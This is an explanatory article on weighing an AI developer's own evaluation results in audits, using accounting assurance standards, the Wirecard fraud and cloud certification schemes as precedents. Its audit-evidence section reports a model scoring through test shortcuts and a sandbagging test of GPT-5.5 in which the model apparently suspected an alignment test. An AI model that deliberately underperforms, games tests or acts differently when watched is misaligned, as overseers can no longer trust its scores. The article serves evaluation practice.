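# When a Vendor's Own Test Results Count as Evidence in an AI Audit

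## What an audit is and what counts as evidence

An AI audit is an outside examination of what a developer claims about its models and its safety practices. The first evidence available is usually the developer's own test results. Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish many of the results. Some tests measure how well a model writes code or answers exam questions. Others check for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Regulators, insurers and customers have to decide how much weight to give these results.

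In a hypothetical case, a developer gives its new model forty hacking tasks and the model solves two. The developer publishes the score and concludes that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. From the publication alone, an outsider can conclude only that the developer reports two successes out of forty, for some version of the model in some set-up. The model could have scored this low because it is bad at hacking, because the developer gave it poor tools or too little time, because a safety filter blocked its attempts, or because half the tasks were impossible. The developer could also have run six sets of tasks and published only the most reassuring score.

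Governments have started to seek outsiders who can tell these cases apart. California's governor signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The heads of leading AI companies have also committed to independent evaluations of their models. These steps give assessors access, which the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes from evidence.

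### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. The evaluators write or collect tasks, each with a way to tell success from failure. In a hacking task, for example, the model might have to retrieve a hidden string of text from a locked server. A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluators place it in a harness, which is software that feeds it prompts, lets it run commands and use other tools, keeps its notes and retries failed actions. They limit the time, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) it can use. Then a script, a person or another model scores the outcome. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a task and later solve it. Careful evaluators therefore run each task many times and report a success rate. Even a low rate can matter. If a model succeeds on one attempt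 in ten, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

The test set-up can change a model's score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes a case from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. When the institute raised the budget on a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising at the top of that range. Scores can also be too high. The evaluation group METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes through shortcuts in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A score therefore describes a model, a harness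 and a budget together. Drawing out a model's strongest performance is called elicitation, and a claim that a model *cannot* do something is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it.

### Who claims, who checks and who relies

The international vocabulary for testing and certification, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the thing audited meets specified requirements. Someone has to set those requirements before the audit begins. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to developers of the most capable AI models. It calls for third parties with deep access to non-public information to verify the developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against standards.

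Accountants divide this kind of work among three parties. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's rules for checking claims other than past financial accounts, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. In an AI audit, these are the developer, the assessor and whoever will act on the assessor's report, perhaps a regulator or a hospital that wants to buy the model. The developer can be one of the users but not the only one. According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence whoever pays. In AI, the developer commonly hires the assessor, which a California legislator quoted by Jefferson Public Radio regards as a possible conflict of interest.

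Product testers classify tests by who performs them. In the simple version from NIST, the US standards institute, the first party is generally the supplier or manufacturer, the second party is generally the purchaser or user, and the third party is an independent body. The developer does first-party testing when it runs its forty hacking tasks, and a bank that tries out the model before buying it does second-party testing.

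Under the formal ISO/IEC definitions, an outside organization does not always count as a third party. If a contractor runs the tests on the developer's behalf and under its control, the work is still first-party, regardless of whose name is on the report. A regulator that enforces consumer protection law counts as a second party because it represents the people who use the product.

Accountants also classify engagements by who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement, the developer measures and the practitioner checks the result, while in a direct engagement the practitioner measures. Relying on a developer's own test results falls under attestation.

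### Claims and criteria

A claim is the specific statement that the evidence has to support. "Our model is safe" is not specific enough, because no test result could settle it. The developer in the example claimed that the model solved two of forty tasks and that it cannot carry out a serious attack. An assessor could fully confirm the first claim and still be able to say very little about the second.

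According to OpenAI, most evaluations are meant to support claims about what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds up, or how several models compare. The test setup has to suit the claim. For example, using the same harness for every model makes a comparison fair, but it can understate what any one model could do with better tools.

Criteria are the benchmarks used to measure something. To test the claim that a model "cannot carry out a serious attack", someone has to decide which tasks represent a serious attack, how many of them the model must fail, and with what budget. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would get reasonably consistent results. It rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints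 resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Hacking ability has the same problem. A model that solves two out of forty tasks looks weak if the criterion is the share of tasks solved, but it could look alarming if the criterion is the hardest task solved and those two were the hardest of the forty.

A developer's criteria need the closest scrutiny for neutrality, because the developer may have chosen the threshold after seeing the score. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria, as well as validate the company's.

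### Sufficiency, relevance and reliability

Auditors look for "sufficient appropriate evidence". "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability.

An assessor first needs enough evidence. If the model failed one of the hacking tasks ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be 26 percent, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. With a hundred failures in a row, that figure drops to 3 percent. How much evidence an assessor needs depends on the stakes. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, the auditor should gather more as the risk of a serious misstatement rises. Better evidence reduces the amount needed, but more of the same bad evidence does not help. An assessor would learn nothing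 about hacking from ten thousand runs in a harness that cannot open a network connection.

Relevance is the connection between the evidence and the claim. A multiple-choice quiz on types of malware is only weakly relevant to whether a model can break into a network. The PCAOB has auditors consider whether a procedure tests the claim directly and whether it is designed to find overstatement or understatement. The second consideration also applies well to AI audits. When a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the error to worry about is understatement, so the assessor needs a test designed to bring out hidden ability, with good tools, a generous budget and no safety filter.

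The reliability of evidence depends on where it comes from and how the assessor got it. The IAASB and the PCAOB both treat evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from outside the company and when auditors obtain it directly rather than second-hand. They also consider internal records more reliable when the company has effective controls over them, and accountants have detailed procedures for testing those controls. For the hacking test, a score in a published report is weak evidence. Full logs that the assessor pulls from the developer's systems are stronger, and a run that the assessor carries out is stronger still.

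Still, the IAASB cautions that an outside source may be unreliable if it lacks knowledge or objectivity. An outside tester with two weeks and a poorly built test harness can easily get a worse result than the developer's own engineers. When different sources agree, they provide stronger evidence than either would alone. If they disagree, the assessor has to find out why.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

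The accountants' standards let an assessor express a conclusion at one of two levels of confidence. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, and the assessor states it positively, as in this model sentence from the IAASB: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". "Material" here means large enough to influence a user's decision. For limited assurance, the lower level, the assessor says only that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company has not complied.

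For the hacking test, an assessor could say in the positive version that, in their opinion, the developer has fairly stated that its model solved two of the forty tasks, or in the negative version that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is unfair.

The wording of the conclusion depends on how much work the practitioner does. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner identifies and assesses the risks that the information is materially wrong, designs procedures to address those risks, and seeks more evidence if the first round is insufficient. For limited assurance, the practitioner identifies the areas where a material error is likely, examines them, and does more work if something looks suspicious. The negative conclusion of a limited engagement is therefore only as informative as the search behind it, and a practitioner who had barely looked could sign one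 in good faith. To guard against this, the IAASB requires a limited engagement to raise users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount, and the report ordinarily describes the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report would.

Other requirements are the same at both levels. Criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance, and the same size of error counts as material. A practitioner who set out to give reasonable assurance but could not get the evidence may not simply switch to limited assurance. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Newer fields have adopted the same two levels. *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from the Kenyan accountancy institute ICPAK, describes them in the international standard for assurance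 on sustainability reports.

AI assessments often fall short of this standard. Brundage and colleagues concede that the lightest engagements they propose, typically a few weeks on a single system, would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. They still think these engagements provide meaningful evidence compared with a developer's word alone.

### Five degrees of outside checking

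The following five degrees describe what an assessor physically did with a developer's test result. No standard defines them, but they cover most cases.

| Degree | What the assessor does | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check | Nothing; the result is self-reported. | None beyond those the developer's own staff find. | Any that the staff overlook or leave in. |
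| Document review | Reads the developer's report. | Contradictions, missing details, conclusions that go further than the numbers. | Facts that the report omits or misstates consistently. |
| Methodology review | Examines how the developer built, ran and scored the tests, without repeating them. | Weak harnesses, small budgets, unfair scoring, tests with little bearing on the claim. | Wrong numbers that look plausible; results that would not recur. |
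| Reperformance of a sample | Runs some of the developer's tests again. | Numbers that do not reproduce, slips in running the tests, lucky runs presented as typical. | Flaws in the design, which the rerun inherits; errors outside the sample. |
| The assessor's own test | Designs and runs a new test. | Blind spots in the developer's tasks, harness and criteria. | Abilities that the new test also fails to elicit; systems the assessor never received. |

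An entry in the table does not automatically include the ones above it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important context as a run gets longer. Suppose a developer left compaction out. An assessor who reran the test would get the same low score and might correctly report that the result reproduces. A methodology reviewer could spot the fault from a description of the harness without running anything, but could not tell whether the model really solved two tasks or twelve.

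An assessor's own test can produce good evidence about the model but leave open whether the developer's published figure is accurate. An assessor who needs to know both has to combine methods. In the months-long engagements that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations to confirm that the company ran them as reported, and also attack the system with their own tests.

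### Honest error and deception

Under the IAASB definition, a misstatement can be intentional or unintentional, and it includes omissions. Both kinds may do the same harm to the user of a report, but the assessor has to look for them in very different ways. A person who made an honest mistake usually leaves it in the records, while a person who means to deceive has thought about which records the assessor will ask for.

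All five degrees are weaker against deception than against error. A dishonest developer writes the document that the document reviewer reads, and supplies the logs and interviews for the methodology review. Reperformance can expose an invented number if the assessor picks the sample and has the model that produced the original score. Even the assessor's own test fails if the developer secretly provides a weaker version of the model. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors in a short engagement through an API (the interface by which outside software queries a model) take the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. Longer engagements can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but they also assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. Auditors could detect deliberate deception only at the upper two of the paper's four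 "AI Assurance Levels", and the methods for those levels were not yet ready in January 2026.

In ordinary assurance work, which is not a fraud investigation, the IAASB lets practitioners accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. Practitioners must still be sceptical, even when they trust the people involved.

Even when a developer is honest, its model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately underperforms because a high score would conflict with some objective. The accountants did not have to consider this possibility. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, checked GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by indicating to the model that high scores might block its deployment or lead its developer to remove the ability being tested. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its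 alignment in 52 percent of those samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. If the model had sandbagged, rerunning the same test might well have produced the same falsely low score. Apollo could detect the suspicion only because it had the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning, as well as its answers.

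## How accounting auditors test evidence from the company itself

Financial auditors work mostly with material from the company under audit. The company keeps the ledgers, prints the invoices and employs the people who answer the auditor's questions. For many transactions there is no other evidence, so standard-setters have specified the work an auditor must do before relying on the company's material.

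The main US rules are in AS 1105. Suppose, for example, that a pump manufacturer reports that its customers owe it $10 million and gives its auditor a list of 2,000 unpaid invoices totaling that amount.

### Sources and quantity

The PCAOB favours outside and first-hand evidence. It also prefers original documents to photocopies and scans, because a copy's reliability depends on the controls over the copying. If an outside party attaches restrictions or disclaimers to its evidence, the auditor has to consider how much they weaken it. For the pump maker, a customer's letter to the auditor would rank highest, followed by a delivery note signed by the customer and kept in the company's files, and then the company's own invoice.

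Auditors do not have to be experts in forgery. But if something suggests that a document is fake or that someone has secretly altered its terms, they have to change or add procedures and consider how this affects the rest of the audit.

Collecting more evidence of the same poor kind does not help. The pump maker's auditor could compare all 2,000 invoices with the sales ledger and find no differences. But if a sales manager had invented a customer, the manager would have entered the sale in the ledger and printed the invoice from it, so the two records would agree anyway. The comparison only tests whether the company's software copies numbers correctly. A single reply from the supposed customer would be better evidence of whether the debt is real.

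### Information produced by the company

When auditors use a list or report the company made, the PCAOB requires them to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also judge whether the list or report is precise and detailed enough for their purpose.

Auditors test accuracy and completeness in opposite directions. To test accuracy, the auditor picks invoices from the list and looks for the customer's order and the shipping record behind each one. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from another source, such as the warehouse's dispatch log, and check that every shipment appears on the list, because checking the listed invoices can't reveal a missing one.

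Which test matters more depends on whether the company would benefit from a higher or lower number. A company that wants to look richer adds false invoices to the list of what customers owe it and leaves bills off the list of what it owes. When a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, test runs that would weaken the claim might be missing, just as the bills might be.

The auditor can instead test controls, the checks a company builds into its own processes. For example, the pump maker's software might block any invoice without a matching shipping record. If the auditor establishes that this check worked all year and that only authorised staff could change the software, they can trace fewer invoices by hand. The PCAOB's current text specifically includes automated checks like this one, as well as general controls over a company's computer systems.

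A figure can be accurate and complete but still not precise enough to be useful. An annual sales total does not help an auditor who suspects that the company recorded January sales in December. Similarly, an assessor cannot tell from an average score over forty hacking tasks which ones the model solved.

### Outside information that passes through the company

Some evidence starts outside the company but reaches the auditor through it, such as a customer's purchase order or a bank's record of a payment. The company has had a chance to edit this evidence, even though it looks like outside evidence. When the PCAOB filed the new rules with the SEC, the US securities regulator, it acknowledged that its standards did not specify what auditors should do with such information in electronic form (*Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, 2024).

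The PCAOB closed the gap with a new paragraph, .10A, for audits of fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor must first learn where the company got the information and how it received, stored and processed it, including any changes it made. Then the auditor either tests whether the company modified the information and evaluates the effect of any changes, or tests the company's controls over how it handles the information.

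The Board softened the second step before the rule took effect. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), inspectors will not fault an auditor for skipping the separate test if the auditor concludes that there is "no more than a remote possibility" of a modification that would make the information unreliable. Auditors must base this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of their other work. This saves effort where tampering is implausible, but an auditor who underestimates the chance of tampering may never test for it.

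An AI assessor faces the same problem when a developer forwards a report from an outside red team, a group hired to attack a system and find its weaknesses. Even if the red team is independent, the assessor still needs to know whether the developer passed on the whole report.

### Asking, watching and repeating

Auditors question a company's employees throughout an audit, and the answers help them decide where to look. But under AS 1105, employees' answers alone are never enough to support a relevant assertion (such as that the customers' debts exist) or to show that a control works. A sales manager who invented a customer will say that the customer is real, and so will an honest bookkeeper whom the manager has fooled.

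Watching people work provides somewhat better evidence. An auditor who observes a stock count learns how employees carry it out that day, but the PCAOB warns that people may behave differently when observed. Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 raise a similar problem, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

When an auditor reperforms a procedure or control, what the results show depends on how the auditor chose the items. Suppose the pump maker's auditor checks the fifty largest invoices because they cover most of the money. The PCAOB does not allow the auditor to project the results onto the other 1,950, because the auditor chose the fifty for a characteristic the others lack. To draw a conclusion about all 2,000 invoices, the auditor needs a representative sample.

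### The company's own specialist

Some figures in a company's accounts require expertise that accountants don't have. For example, an actuary estimates what a pension plan will cost, and a petroleum engineer estimates how much oil is in the ground. These specialists may well be the company's own employees. Appendix A of AS 1105 covers this situation, and it is accounting's closest precedent for an AI developer's in-house evaluation team. In both cases, skilled employees produce a technical result that their employer wants to publish, and an outsider has to decide whether to rely on it.

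The precedent is the appendix's reasoning. The appendix itself might not apply to an evaluation team even in a financial audit, because the PCAOB excludes specialists in information technology and income tax from it.

The auditor first assesses the specialist's competence by looking at professional qualifications, experience with this type of work and reputation in the field. Next, the auditor looks for anything that gives the company power over the specialist's judgments, such as employment, ownership, contract terms or family ties. The auditor may read the specialist's contract or send a questionnaire about these relationships.

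An auditor can use the work of a specialist employed by the company, but has to obtain more persuasive evidence when the company has more influence over the specialist, the specialist is less skilled, the risk of misstatement is higher, or the work is more important to the conclusion. In an AI audit, a developer would have very strong influence over an evaluator who owns shares in it and reports to the executive in charge of the release.

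The auditor then examines the data, assumptions and methods behind the specialist's result. The auditor has to test the accuracy and completeness of any company data the specialist used, as with other company data. For example, an actuary can make no mistakes and still reach a wrong result if the company's list leaves out a thousand pensioners.

Assumptions can change a result just as much. Suppose the company must pay its pensioners $100 million in twenty years. If the actuary assumes that money set aside today will earn 5 percent a year, the company needs $37.7 million now. At 4 percent, it needs $45.6 million, 21 percent more, from the same data and arithmetic. The token budget had a comparable effect in the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack.

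If the specialist developed an assumption, the auditor compares it with relevant information, such as market conditions, past experience and what others in the field generally accept. If management supplied the assumption, the auditor follows the PCAOB's separate rules for management's estimates. An assessor of an AI evaluation should likewise find out who chose the test's budget. If a product manager set the limits and the evaluators only ran the test within them, the evaluators' competence is no evidence that the limits were reasonable.

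Finally, the auditor considers whether the method suits the purpose and whether the specialist's findings support the company's claim. The PCAOB ordinarily expects extra work if the findings conflict with other evidence, the specialist's report contains disclaimers about its use, or the specialist has a conflict of interest. An auditor who lacks the knowledge to judge the method may need to bring in another specialist.

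The table shows how these checks might apply to AI. The last column is an analogy and not part of any audit standard.

| What the auditor examines | Pension actuary | In-house AI evaluation team |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Professional licence, experience with similar plans | Experience in building and running tests of the same ability |
| Company's influence | Employment, fees, family ties | Employment, shares, a release date that depends on the result |
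| Data | Ages, pay and service of plan members | Task files, run logs, the list of all runs |
| Assumptions | Investment return, life expectancy | Token budget, number of attempts, the level of skill that counts as dangerous |
| Method | Calculation of the pension's present cost | Harness, scoring, calculation of the success rate |

### Internal auditors and what they may not do

Internal auditors are employees who check other employees' work. An AI developer could have a similar group, separate from the evaluation team, that reviews the team's tests before publication.

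*ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (IAASB, 2013) allows an external auditor to use internal auditors' work only if they are competent, work systematically with quality control, and hold a position in the company that supports their objectivity. Checks by people who don't meet all three conditions count as internal controls, not audit work, and the external auditor has to test them as controls. The same would apply to checks by a developer's evaluation engineers who review one another's results.

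The US equivalent, AS 2605 in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, describes how an external auditor assesses the objectivity of a company's internal auditors. The external auditor considers whether the head of internal audit reports to a sufficiently senior officer and has direct access to the board, and whether the board oversees that person's hiring and dismissal. The external auditor also looks for rules that bar internal auditors from auditing departments where they recently worked or where their relatives hold important posts.

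Even good internal auditors can replace only some of the external auditor's work. For a minor item with low risk and little room for judgment, such as prepaid expenses, the PCAOB lets the external auditor decide that no direct testing is necessary. For material amounts where risk or subjectivity is high, such as major accounting estimates, the external auditor has to do some of the testing. A dangerous-capability result would resemble a major accounting estimate, because the stakes are high and the evaluators make many judgments in designing and scoring the test.

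The external auditor also has to check the internal auditors' work. The IAASB requires the external auditor to reperform some of it. In the US, the external auditor can test either items that the internal auditors examined or similar items that they did not, and then compares the results. Testing similar items is a better check on whether the internal auditors chose favourable items to examine.

In some countries, internal auditors may also carry out procedures for the external auditor, under the external auditor's supervision. The company must first agree in writing not to interfere. The IAASB does not allow the external auditor to give them:

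- work that involves significant judgments in the audit;
- work on higher risks that requires more than limited judgment;
- work on matters in which they took part and on which internal audit has reported, or will report, to management or the board;
- decisions about how far to rely on internal audit.

The external auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion and cannot share that responsibility with the company's staff.

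AS 2605 dates from the early 1990s, and the IIA, the internal auditors' professional institute, has urged the PCAOB to modernise it. The IIA has an interest in this, because its members would gain from a larger role. The PCAOB has not listed the use of internal auditors among its potential focus areas.

### Signed statements from management

Management also gives the auditor a letter of written representations. In the US, the chief executive and chief financial officer normally sign it. Among other things, they state that they have made all financial records available and that the company has no undisclosed side agreements, and they say whether they know of any fraud. The letter has the same date as the auditor's report, so it covers events up to that date.

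Auditors must obtain management's representation letter but may not base their conclusion on it alone. The XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580*, New Zealand's edition of the international standard, says written representations "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". The IAASB began revising the international standard in 2004, partly because of concerns that auditors might be relying too heavily on these letters, according to its staff's *Basis for Conclusions*.

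Representations are most useful where little other evidence can exist. If the pump maker plans to close a division, the plan may exist mainly in its managers' heads, so the auditor asks them to put it in writing. Written representations also make it harder for managers to claim later that they misunderstood a question. If other evidence contradicts one representation, the auditor has to investigate and consider whether the others are still reliable.

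A signed statement cannot replace access either. Suppose the pump maker refuses to let the auditor contact its customers, but its executives sign a letter confirming every debt. If the auditor considers the contact necessary and the amount is material, the PCAOB treats the refusal as a scope limitation despite the letter, and the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An assessor is in the same position when an AI developer signs a statement about its test logs but will not show them.

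### Confirmation from outside the company

To confirm a debt or a bank balance, the auditor writes to an outside party who knows the answer and gets a written reply. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, in force for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025, the auditor, rather than the company, chooses the items, sends the requests and receives the replies directly. The auditor treats an oral reply as no reply and, if a written reply goes to the company, asks the sender to resend it directly to the auditor.

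The wording of the request affects how reliable the reply is. An auditor can ask a customer, "Do you owe $40,000?", or leave the amount blank for the customer to fill in. The blank form may give more reliable evidence, because a careless customer can't simply agree, but fewer people return it. Some auditors ask for a reply only if the customer disagrees. The PCAOB does not accept these requests alone as sufficient evidence, since silence could mean that the customer agrees, never opened the letter or does not exist.

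The auditor also has to consider whether the person replying is knowledgeable and unbiased, and whether the request has the right address. A reply from an unexpected address may mean someone intercepted it. Auditors can send requests through an electronic service, but not if the company can override the service's controls against tampering.

The PCAOB's rules are strictest for cash that a third party holds. The auditor must confirm the balance or get the information directly from the source, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. For customers' debts, but not for cash, auditors may instead use documents from the company, such as records of later payments, if experience shows that getting direct evidence is not feasible.

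Confirmation from outside parties is hard to apply to AI test results. A bank knows how much money its customer has, but usually nobody outside the developer knows how its model performed in an internal test. An assessor could ask an outside contractor about tests the contractor ran. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's usage records might also help show whether the developer did more runs than it reported. Neither source would confirm the score of a test the developer ran alone.

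### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much testing to do by considering how likely a material error is and how likely they are to miss it. The PCAOB's AS 1101 divides the problem into parts. Inherent risk is the susceptibility of a figure to material error before anyone considers the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. Textbooks usually multiply the three:

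*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent, assesses inherent risk at 80 percent and, after testing the controls, assesses control risk at 50 percent. The allowed detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50), or 12.5 percent. If the auditor does not rely on the controls at all, control risk is 100 percent and the allowed detection risk falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.80, or 6.25 percent.

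Suppose an error, if present, affects 5 percent of a large set of records, and the auditor will recognise it in any affected record. The auditor needs a random sample of 41 records to reduce the chance of missing the error to 12.5 percent, and 55 records to reduce it to 6.25 percent. Trusting the controls therefore lets the auditor test 14 fewer records. But if the controls were worthless and the auditor tested only 41 records, the true audit risk would be about 10 percent, twice the target.

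The 5 percent target is also easy to misread because it is a share of all audits, not just those in which the auditor finds nothing. In 100 audits like the first one, 60 have no material error, and the auditor finds the error in 35 and misses it in 5. The auditor therefore finds nothing in 65 audits and has missed an error in 5 of those, or about 8 percent. In 100 audits without useful controls, 20 have no material error, and the auditor finds the error in 75 and misses it in 5. The auditor then finds nothing in only 25 audits and has missed an error in 5 of those, or 20 percent. The audit risk is 5 percent in both cases, but finding nothing is much less reassuring when an error was likely to begin with.

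The standards do not require any of these figures. The PCAOB sets no percentages. It describes audit risk as "a function of" its components and requires auditors to reduce that risk to "an appropriately low level". Multiplying the components also works poorly for fraud, because it treats a failure of the controls and a failure of the audit as independent. A finance director who bypasses the company's controls may also forge the documents that the auditor will examine.

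The model is more useful to an AI assessor as a way of thinking than as a calculation. The developer's checks on its own tests correspond to the controls. An assessor who has not tested those checks, or has found them weak, has to do more testing.

### What inspectors have found

Auditors often fail to follow these rules. *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (PCAOB, 2024) reports that about 17 percent of inspectors' comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles included failures to sufficiently test the accuracy and completeness of company data or other data and reports. A comment form is the inspectors' first notice to an audit firm of a possible deficiency, so the figure is a share of those notices, not of all audits.

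Some auditors selected items for testing from a company's list without making sure the list was complete, even for an account with a significant risk. Others accepted the company's data on pension plan members or oil reserves without testing it, although the company's specialists had based their estimates on it. Inspectors repeatedly found auditors who judged whether a company's revenue was plausible by comparing it with an expectation based on the company's own reports, without assessing whether those reports were reliable.

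More recent figures count audits with any kind of serious deficiency, meaning that the firm issued its report without enough appropriate evidence for its opinion. Across all inspected firms, the rate fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 39 percent in 2024, according to the PCAOB. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the rate for the four largest firms fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34 and 33 percent in 2025.

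The sudden drop at the largest firms has met with some doubt. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of 17 percent in 2025. The post also objects that the PCAOB, which published a staff study of the previous year's improvement, offered no such explanation this time. The rates alone cannot show whether the audits became much better or the inspectors caught a smaller share of the problems.

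An audit deficiency also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors found deficiencies in three of 64 Deloitte audits.

### Wirecard's bank balances

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that half of its revenue and €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean audit reports for more than a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

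According to Fortune (2020), Wirecard had claimed to hold the missing money at OCBC Bank in Singapore, supposedly to settle accounts with partners who processed payments in Asia. In 2019, Wirecard said that the money had moved to the Philippines, and EY said that it had seen statements from the accounts there. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee in Singapore had ever held such an account at the bank. In a special forensic audit, another accounting firm, KPMG, could not confirm that the money in the Philippines had ever existed.

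A bank statement originates outside the company, but its value as evidence depends on how it reached the auditor. If it came through the company or its trustee, someone with an interest in the answer could have forged it. Under the current US rule on cash, auditors reduce this risk by getting the information directly from the bank. In the Wirecard case, a direct answer from OCBC would have contradicted the company's claim about where the money had been.

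The official finding is less specific than the press reports. APAS (2023), Germany's audit regulator, found breaches of professional duty in the audits of Wirecard and its banking subsidiary for 2016 to 2018. It took action against the audit firm and five auditors. Seven others gave up their licences, which ended the cases against them. The regulator fined the firm €500,000 and banned it from new audits of companies of public interest for two years, according to Reuters' *EY fined, banned from some audits in Germany over Wirecard scandal* (2023). The regulator did not name the firm, but Wirecard's annual reports list EY as its auditor for those years.

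EY attributed the shortfall in the accounts to a sophisticated global fraud. That may be true, and it is consistent with the regulator's finding, because a company can deceive auditors who have also neglected their duties.

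## How cloud security schemes treat a provider's own tests

A company that keeps its records with a cloud provider usually can't inspect the provider's data centres or read its access logs, and a large provider couldn't let in every customer who asked. Industry bodies and governments have therefore set up schemes in which one examination serves many customers. All the schemes start with material from the provider, and they differ mostly in how much of it an outsider tests.

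The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, keeps a public registry called STAR, where providers publish answers to a security questionnaire. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm tests the provider's security controls. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, requires that an assessor it recognises carry out technical testing. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for products such as firewalls and smart cards, a laboratory repeats some of the developer's tests and adds its own.

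| Scheme | What the provider or developer supplies | What the assessor does | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR Level 1 | Answers to a questionnaire | Nothing | The provider has publicly made these statements |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | A system description and an assertion | Examines the design of the controls on one date | The controls were suitable on that date, provided that people followed them |
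| SOC 2 Type 2 | The same, plus records from a whole period | Also tests how the controls operated | The controls worked well enough in that period, apart from any problems in the opinion or the list of exceptions |
| FedRAMP | Documents, scans and results of automated checks | Inspects and tests both the system and the provider's checks | An assessor tested the security measures, but known and unknown risks may remain |
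| Common Criteria with sample testing | The product, test plans, and expected and actual results | Repeats a sample of the tests and runs new ones | One version of the product behaved as specified in those tests |

### The STAR questionnaire

At STAR Level 1, a provider fills in a standard questionnaire and submits it to the registry. According to Microsoft's *Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) STAR Self-Assessment*, the questionnaire has more than 250 questions. They come from a list of security controls whose fourth version has 197 objectives in 17 areas. Microsoft publishes its answers for Azure, Dynamics 365 and Office 365. Providers update their self-assessments annually, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

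For each question, the provider answers yes, no or not applicable, and can explain how it meets the requirement. One question asks whether the provider has independent audits at least once a year. A "yes" may well be true, but the reader has only the provider's word for it. The Cloud Security Alliance itself describes Level 1 as "self-attestation of self-assessment".

The questionnaire is still more useful than marketing. Every provider gets the same questions, so a customer can compare answers and notice when one is evasive. A "no" is fairly credible because it goes against the provider's interest. AI developers mostly choose which evaluations to publish, so a fixed list of questions would make any gaps visible, although it could not show whether the answers were true.

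Level 2 adds an outside audit. The Cloud Security Alliance requires the provider to have a SOC 2 Type 2 report or a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The provider completes the Level 1 questionnaire, then hires a certified STAR auditor to examine it against the alliance's controls. The auditor treats the provider's answers as claims and has to find evidence for them. A customer who hears that a provider is "in the STAR registry" should therefore first ask which level it has.

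### What a SOC 2 auditor examines

The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, designed System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports for companies that provide services to other companies. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the provider chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data.

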